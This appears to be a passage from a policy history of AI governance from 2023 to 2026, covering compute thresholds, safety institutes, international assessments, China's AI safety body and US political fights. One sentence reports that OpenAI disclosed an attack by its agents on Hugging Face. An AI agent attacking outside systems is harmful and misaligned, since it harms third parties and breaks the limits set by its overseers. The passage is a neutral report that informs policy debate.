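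The Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

### California and New York

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, so in this case the link between the network and the bill is public. An early version also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version dropped this test and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The change gave companies more certainty but would have exempted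 cheaper models that were just as capable.

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". Wiener replied, according to SecurityWeek, that the 10²⁶ line was a clear way to exempt many models from safety testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security.

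Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides developers into two groups. It accepted thresholds as a practical compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also used the 10²⁶ threshold. It imposed lighter duties, mainly publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that governments should demand less when the measure is cruder.

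New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original test combined 10²⁶ operations with $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, which they did in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that the new text closely follows California's law. The documents are therefore much stronger evidence that California influenced New York than that any research paper influenced either state.

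| Measure | Main trigger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **US executive order, 2023** | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **EU AI Act, 2024** | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| **California SB 1047, 2024** | 10²⁶ operations and a cost of over $100 million | Vetoed |
| **California SB 53, 2025** | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
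| **New York RAISE Act, 2025** | As in SB 53, after the 2026 amendment | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. A year after it appeared, Hooker (2024) called the compute thresholds in force "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. One section opens with a line from Jon Danielsson, a critic of banks' risk models: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Those models produce a single number, value at risk, which many countries had earlier built into their rules.

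Hooker argued that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 22 times as many parameters.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks because the laws count operations, not parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the standard formula Falcon used only about five times as much computation. Falcon still did worse, which supports Hooker's point, but both models were far below either government's threshold.

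Hooker had a better example in the biological threshold. The model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, and the model would then face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

Hooker also complained that governments had not said exactly what to count. For example, many systems pass a request through several models, and it was unclear whether developers should add up the computation behind all of them. Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to cover models above a certain percentile each year, and an index that combined computation with other measures. A percentile would adjust as the industry changed, but it would cover the top few models even in a year when none was dangerous, and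 exempt the rest even if many of them were dangerous.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. If they halved it every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, an eighth of the European threshold. Heim and Koessler found that the computation used in the largest training runs had quadrupled each year since 2010. If that growth continued, the largest runs would grow 64-fold over the same three years. A fixed threshold would then cover models far behind the leaders and still miss new ones as capable as those it was meant to cover in 2023.

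Distillation transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one, often by training the small model on text the large one has written. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the student on it takes another 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts the generation of synthetic data toward the European threshold, but the total is still less than a tenth of that threshold.

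Reinforcement learning improves a model after its initial training, called pre-training. The model attempts problems such as mathematical proofs or computer programs, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Heim and Koessler advised governments to ignore computation spent after pre-training, which was usually about 1 per cent of the pre-training total and at most about 14 per cent for large models. This soon became bad advice. xAI's charts for Grok 4, released in July 2025, showed about as much computation going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. The recommendation now fits practice less well than Recital 111, which counts work done to improve a model before its release, and SB 53, which also counts reinforcement learning.

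Finally, a developer or user can use more computation when running the model, a stage engineers call inference. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a computer can check the answers, as it can when the task is to break into a test server. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. If each attempt takes 2,000 tokens, a 405-billion-parameter model performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in all, less than one 200-millionth of the number used to train it.

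*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold it examined ignored the computation used for inference. It suggests that a system relying heavily on inference might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training for an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference too. This would measure ability more fully, but the threshold would lose one of its main advantages, which is that developers can estimate the relevant computation before training. They cannot know in advance how long future users will let the model run.

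### Is a first filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in a 2024 paper. They agreed that computation was a crude measure and would probably become cruder, but thought Hooker had misunderstood its purpose and misdescribed the existing rules. Neither the American order nor the AI Act treated every model above the threshold as dangerous. The order mostly required companies to report what they were doing, and the Act let developers argue for an exemption. Testing a model's abilities directly would be more accurate, but tests were immature and expensive, and nobody could run them before the model existed.

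This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because further tests can identify those models and regulators can then relax the rules for them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because no one has to run the further tests on a model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, but only after noticing it.

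DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how this can happen. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The next month DeepSeek released R1, built from V3 largely through reinforcement learning, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. A model close to the best in the world had apparently fallen below a threshold meant to identify such models, though this does not mean R1 was dangerous.

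Heim and Koessler expected the link between computation and risk to change gradually, and thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. OpenAI released o1 a month after the August 2024 version of their paper. Their forecast was partly right, since the leading companies kept spending heavily on training, but it underestimated how much computation would move to later stages.

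The European threshold also covers far more models than it did in 2024. In July of that year, Heim and Koessler could name only four models that had probably crossed it, though they thought there might be a handful more. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months. That May, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave a count of more than 30, attributed to the research group Epoch AI, but the same website has elsewhere given 12, so the exact number is uncertain.

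### A known simplification that nobody updated

The proposers had described much of this problem at the start. Anderljung and colleagues warned that the same number of operations would produce greater abilities over time, so more dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improved, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. They noted that someone could take a published model from below the threshold and train it past that point. One of their main uncertainties was whether advanced AI would continue to need large amounts of resources. The network also studied the general danger, which an article summarised in the Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls the "governance misspecification problem". It arises when a legal rule relies on a substitute measure that stops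 working.

The threshold was therefore mostly a known simplification, but its leading defenders shared the mistaken expectation that computation after pre-training would remain small. Nobody drafting the laws made provision for inference. Hooker had warned about both inference and distillation before most of the evidence was available, so governments had access to a qualified dissenter, as the bank supervisors did before 2008.

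Legislators kept many of the caveats but did not adopt the automatic adjustment. President Biden's order told the commerce secretary to update its thresholds regularly, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In California, a state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions, but only a new law can change them. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act.

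The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. European legislators amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to address delays in implementing it. That October, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave the threshold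 as 10²⁵.

The delay is partly due to a dilemma. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a given ability now takes less computation. But they also let more small companies build capable models, and a lower threshold would burden many of them. Raising it would let regulators concentrate on the leaders but would exempt more models like DeepSeek's. No single number can both cover efficiently trained models and spare small companies, so the criteria that the Commission has put aside may matter more than the number it is reviewing.

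On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a different measure, a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The results will determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the National Security Agency decides when a model has reached that level and that developers submit their models voluntarily. Such a test could catch a dangerous model even if little computation went into it. But a developer can work out whether a model will cross the 10²⁶ threshold before buying any chips, whereas it cannot work out in advance how a finished model will do on a secret test.

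## Safety institutes, the international AI report and the dialogues with China

In April 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large, broadly trained systems behind chatbots. It presented the taskforce mainly as a way for Britain to build and adopt the technology safely. Seven months later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tested the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. This put experts in government posts, the kind of institutionalisation Haas described. Other governments soon set up similar institutes, though some had different purposes.

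### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who took charge of the taskforce in June 2023, had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring against a race to "God-like AI". His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, alongside senior national security officials. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, within 81 days the taskforce had hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI companies. It had also recruited two academics, David Krueger and Yarin Gal, to lead research. Jade Leung of OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, who was known for her work on bias and accountability, joined later, so not all the recruits worried mainly about catastrophe.

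Unlike Britain's pandemic advisers, these experts worked for the government full time and ran their own tests.

In November 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park. It made severe risks from the most capable models the main subject and, despite criticism at home, invited China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the resulting declaration, in which Britain, the United States, China, 25 other countries and the European Union acknowledged the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. The declaration imposed no rules, but it mattered for agenda setting because 28 governments had now accepted in writing the problem that the AI policy network had been describing for years.

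Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first two AI safety institutes.

### The copies

By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had an institute or something they called its equivalent. The Centre for Future Generations compared several of them in 2024:

| Body | Home in government | Early funding | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Safety Institute** | Science and technology department | £100 million | Testing models, safety research, summits |
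| **US AI Safety Institute** | NIST, the standards agency | $10 million for 2024/25 | Testing models, safety research, standards |
| **EU AI Office** | European Commission | €46.5 million | Enforcing the AI Act, codes of practice, testing |
| **Singapore's Digital Trust Centre** | Media and communications authority | S$50 million in 2022 | Testing, safe design, labelling AI content |
| **Japan AI Safety Institute** | Information technology agency | Unclear | Test methods, possible standards |

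Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The British institute later had more than 100 staff and an annual budget of about £50 million, nearly seven times the American institute's earlier annual funding. Yet most of the leading developers were American. Some companies told the Centre that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. This is hearsay, but it fits the difference in money and staff.

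The EU AI Office was the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers. The European Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute only after other countries had begun setting up their own. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its AI safety unit, while the American institute had taken 74 days to appoint a head of AI safety. The Centre doubted that one office could both win companies' trust and enforce the law against them. This argument has some merit, but an institute that depends on trust can test only what a company agrees to show it.

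The American institute chose Christiano, who had sat on the British taskforce's board, as its head of AI safety. Moves like this help a new institute learn quickly. They also mean that when two governments appear to have reached the same view separately, both may be relying on one person's judgement.

The institutes' purpose changed as more countries set them up. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Both, like Canada, divided the work among existing organisations. Several of the newer institutes concentrated on privacy, bias or harmful content. The network's theory therefore spread less widely than the number of institutes suggests.

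### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a joint assessment of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The first full edition was the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of its advisory panel, and 100 experts contributed. The second edition, by Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), concentrated on emerging risks from general-purpose AI. Its panel had nominees from 29 countries and the same three organisations, and more than 100 experts contributed.

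Governments chose the advisory panel, but Bengio and the other experts had full discretion over the report's content. This protects the report from a government that dislikes a finding. It also makes the choice of writers important. Many came from the AI policy network. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* included people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Apollo Research and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as Elizabeth Seger, who had led GovAI's study of open models. Britain's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, provided the secretariat.

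The report records disagreement within its text rather than in separate dissenting opinions. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is more honest than giving an average, but a minister cannot tell from the text how many experts held each view, who they were, or whether the sceptics came mostly from one field.

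Like the ozone assessment of the 1980s, the international AI report gives governments a shared body of evidence to argue from. But no treaty requires them to review their AI rules when the report appears, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires such reviews for ozone.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a second assessment body with more formal rules, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot join, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

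More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's science panel on AI, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended a list. The General Assembly approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected to the UN's involvement in governing AI and called the selection "nontransparent". Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, whose ties to a state-owned bank it considered a possible conflict of interest. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also records that Britain asked that the panel agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and publish it.

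The panel first met in March and published its first report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a broad consensus and explains that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 40 members accept a given finding.

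The wider membership broadened the report, which discusses what happens when AI works badly in most of the world's languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence telling patients what they had been given intravenously. A group that mainly studied catastrophe might well have left this out. The panel's mandate, rather than any expert's choice, excludes military uses of AI.

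The two assessments are less independent on catastrophic risk than their separate mandates suggest. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, contributed to both assessments. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Bengio's 2025 report used the same phrase. The UN report also cites the 2026 safety report on recent progress, the weakness of current governance and the misuse of open models.

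In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defended having many such bodies. They compared AI governance to the internet, which keeps working when one connection fails because information can take another route. They thought some duplication was useful because it let governments try different approaches. But the analogy depends on the routes failing separately, and two panels that share a chair and a source will catch fewer of each other's mistakes than two that share neither.

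In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, a 2025 paper, the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani argued that several institutions already produced evidence and a few had begun to synthesise it, but none helped AI scientists form a consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, begin with small trials of consensus-building that drew on the experience of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He rejected the objections that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus and that a conference should keep out of policy.

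Unlike the two existing assessments, the conference could draw on thousands of researchers whom neither governments nor the network had picked. However, AI companies employ many of its leading authors, and it attracts far more people who build AI than people who study its effects on schools or courts. A consensus there could therefore still omit issues that all the participants had overlooked.

### How China got its own institute

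Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In 2021 a committee led by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published ethical norms for China's science ministry. One norm was that AI should remain under human control at all times. The government was more concerned at the time about what citizens might learn from AI, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots were largely meant to protect official control over information.

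From 2023 Chinese experts joined a series of international statements on AI. In May several of them signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. In October Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement in Oxford. It was the first from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings much like the Pugwash conferences. The organisers included Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing about AI.

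Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace how this group obtained its own institution:

1. The British and American institutes, announced in November 2023, gave Chinese experts a model and a reason to want a counterpart.
2. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, after the American physicist Max Tegmark had raised it.
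3. The following month the Communist Party's leadership made a system for supervising AI safety one of its goals for the next five years.
4. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.
5. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut at a side event of the Paris summit.

The association is a coalition of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test models, though some of its members did. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was its main public champion and described it as China's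 equivalent of the other institutes.

### Borrowed idea or shared concern?

The association clearly borrowed its institutional form. Its launch document described the work of AI safety institutes as evaluation, research and setting standards, largely the same functions that Britain had given its own institute. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed a Chinese version of the safety commitments that AI developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

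It is harder to say where the concern came from. The 2021 norms appeared two years before Bletchley, and Fu had led work on principles for controllable AI as early as 2019, so the summit cannot have created the concern. But Chinese scientists had been reading foreign colleagues' work and collaborating with them all along. Yao, for example, taught at American universities for many years before moving to Tsinghua. Because the community that shares the concern spans several countries, it may not have originated in any one of them.

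The Chinese experts had views of their own. Bengio had warned that publishing powerful models could be catastrophic. In the article announcing the association, Fu countered that openness makes flaws easier to find, though she granted that open models were easier to misuse. She may have believed this, but the argument also suited a country whose companies were among the leading developers of open models. Historians similarly struggle to tell whether the Soviet negotiators who used American arguments against missile defence believed them.

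Singer and colleagues think the party's leaders supported the association largely to gain a place in international discussions, while their priority at home remained economic growth. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". This suggests the leaders were listening to the experts, but as of June 2025 nobody had shown that the experts had changed a Chinese law.

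Members of the network wrote the Carnegie study. Guest works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Singer contributed to the 2026 safety report. They call the association a significant victory for China's experts on catastrophic risk, and readers should allow for their sympathy with that cause. But they also report the association's lack of staff, budget and testing, which advocates would probably have played down.

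China has since created a larger institution. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to establish an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai. A coalition of academics with no budget is therefore no longer the main sign of how China wants to cooperate on AI.

### New names and new politics

At Seoul, governments and companies planned to agree on thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but they did not. France had dropped "safety" from the event's title, calling it the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement.

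Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This hurt the network's critics, who had wanted more attention to bias, more than it hurt the network. The American institute's first director resigned soon after President Trump took office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept many of the institute's functions.

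The institutes' international network, founded in November 2024 with ten members, also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States, the network's first chair, remained a member. NIST (2026) said the American centre would use the discussions to advocate for American interests and for rigorous measurement.

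The network's technical work continued through these changes. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's topics, which include how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability.

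Common methods are useful because a Japanese result means little to a Canadian official if the two countries' institutes measure different things. But they could also create a common blind spot, as the banks' risk models did, if they fail to bring out a dangerous ability. So far, the members have kept some variety in their methods. Singapore's institute has examined how to test whole systems as people use them, not just the underlying models, while France's recommends starting with quick, inexpensive tests and going deeper only where the results show something.

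In May 2026 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the evaluation in a letter about the centre's work. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

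It also kept losing directors. The White House had removed Collin Burns after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Quartz (2026) found no official explanation. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that the centre had no permanent director and was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content (Khanna, 2026). The centre still had no director in November, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

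The British institute had survived a change of governing party in July 2024. It had far more money than the American institute, and the British government had promised to maintain its funding until 2030, whereas Congress set the American institute's funding year by year. Building a group's ideas into an institution evidently protects them only as well as the institution itself is protected. An agency that tests models but cannot publish the results still informs its own government, but it can no longer warn other governments.

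### When governments lose interest

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, recommended that experts take three approaches at once. They can try to revive political interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. They can take the level of interest as given and propose measures that also serve other goals. They can also prepare detailed plans for the moment when an accident or a startling new AI ability changes politicians' minds.

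Whittlestone's examples of measures with several benefits include using AI to develop vaccines, which could help against engineered diseases, and preparing for attacks on power or water systems. A body that monitors AI progress can also serve ministers who care mainly about growth or national security, and Britain's institute has survived partly because it is useful to them. Whittlestone insists that the other benefits must be genuine, because advocates should not promote safety policies under false pretences. This condition also matters for the experts' credibility, because if they recommend the same agency whether a minister's priority is safety, growth or defence, the minister may reasonably ask what evidence would change their recommendation.

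Preparing for a crisis makes sense if, as Haas thought, leaders turn to experts after a shock. But Britain's abandoned pandemic strategy shows that a plan written during a quiet period needs outside critics while there is still time to change it.

Interest had begun to return by the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The institutes had spent three years learning how to run such tests, mostly on models that companies had volunteered.

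## The American political fight over the AI network, 2025–2026

The AI policy network lost its access to the White House in January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which RAND had helped draft. By September 2026, the Trump administration was presenting effective altruism, a movement many of the network's members belong to, as the opposite of "Americanism".

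Some in the network had hoped to keep their access. When Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks to advise him on AI, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risk, called Sacks "experienced and thoughtful" and said it looked forward to working with him. But Sacks had already condemned Biden's order in posts quoted by Goldman (2024), writing that America's great asset was AI innovation driven by a "completely free and unregulated market", and that the order had just ended it.

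Vice President JD Vance announced the new approach at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*), and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). That summer the administration's AI Action Plan dismantled many federal rules on AI research. In December Trump also signed an order meant to weaken state AI laws (Fortune, 2026).

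### The case against the network

Sacks first argued that the experts had been wrong. In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because five large American companies were competing to build the best models and none had gained a monopoly (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reproduces the post). This was a fair test, since some people had feared that one model would dominate all the others, and a government had reason to doubt their other forecasts if that one failed. But competition only reduces the danger that one company controls everything. It does not stop criminals from misusing a model, and it leaves companies less time to check their models for other dangers. Sacks himself added that the situation could change.

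In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their funding to a few donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Weiss-Blatt was right that the funding is concentrated. This makes the groups' agreement weaker evidence for their warning, but it does not show that the warning is false.

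Vance made the best version of the argument about incumbents in his Paris speech. He said that the people demanding the most regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued that when such a company asks for safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a good question to ask about any particular rule, but his argument was less convincing as a general account of who wanted regulation, because the leading companies disagreed. OpenAI's president later helped pay for the main campaign against strict AI laws, while Anthropic paid for the campaign in favour of them.

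The most influential argument in Washington was about China. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. Sacks worried that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the AI race. The think tank NIPP (2026) argued that international rules would do little to restrain the rivalry and would probably hurt the United States more than China.

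The reasoning behind the argument about foreign competition is stronger than the slogans. If American rules slow only American companies, a dangerous model will still arrive, but a rival government will control it. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. If American developers are eight months ahead, a compulsory test that takes six weeks uses up less than a fifth of their lead. If the rules together take ten months, they lose all of it.

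### The attacks of September 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automated development of AI. In September the heads of several leading companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, also called for a slower pace.

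Trump responded by calling fears of AI a hoax. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026) reported these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a wider effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

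Effective altruism began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good. Many of its members have since concluded that preventing catastrophes, including one caused by AI, should come before most other causes. The movement overlaps heavily with the network's funders and many of its researchers, but it also includes people who work only on malaria or farm animals. Of the company heads who asked for a slowdown, Amodei has the closest ties to the movement, though he denies being a member.

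The attacks largely ignored these distinctions. A memo by one of Trump's political advisers, who did not work for the White House, circulated there that month. It claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, noted in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it named Amodei as a builder of the movement but did not tie him directly to its more unusual causes. They added that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had said she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

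The effective altruism movement is an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70 per cent leaned left, about 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's article, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks on the movement as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. The movement also had critics on the left, including Gyauch-Lewis (2026), who argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified their wealth and power.

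The most detailed version of the charge came from a conservative student newspaper. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged that effective altruists had planned to use the Hugging Face attack to win public support for a government slowdown. Two nonprofits had helped organise the employees' letter, and Wang traced their leaders or funders to groups in the movement. These ties are evidence of a network, and readers of the letter would have benefited from knowing about them, but they are poor evidence of a plot. OpenAI was the source of the incident and disclosed it jointly with Hugging Face, and employees of every leading American developer signed the letter. A network that had prepared for years to respond to such an event would also have moved quickly without a secret plan, as Haas expected experts to do after a shock.

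Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary, that the companies already did some of these things, and that its text allowed for the steps to become law later. The network had long proposed outside audits, and some of its proposals were still on the White House agenda even though its members had lost their access there.

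### Money in the midterms

Both sides also turned to elections, mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, aiming to elect a Congress that would prefer light regulation. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in New York City and lost in June. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

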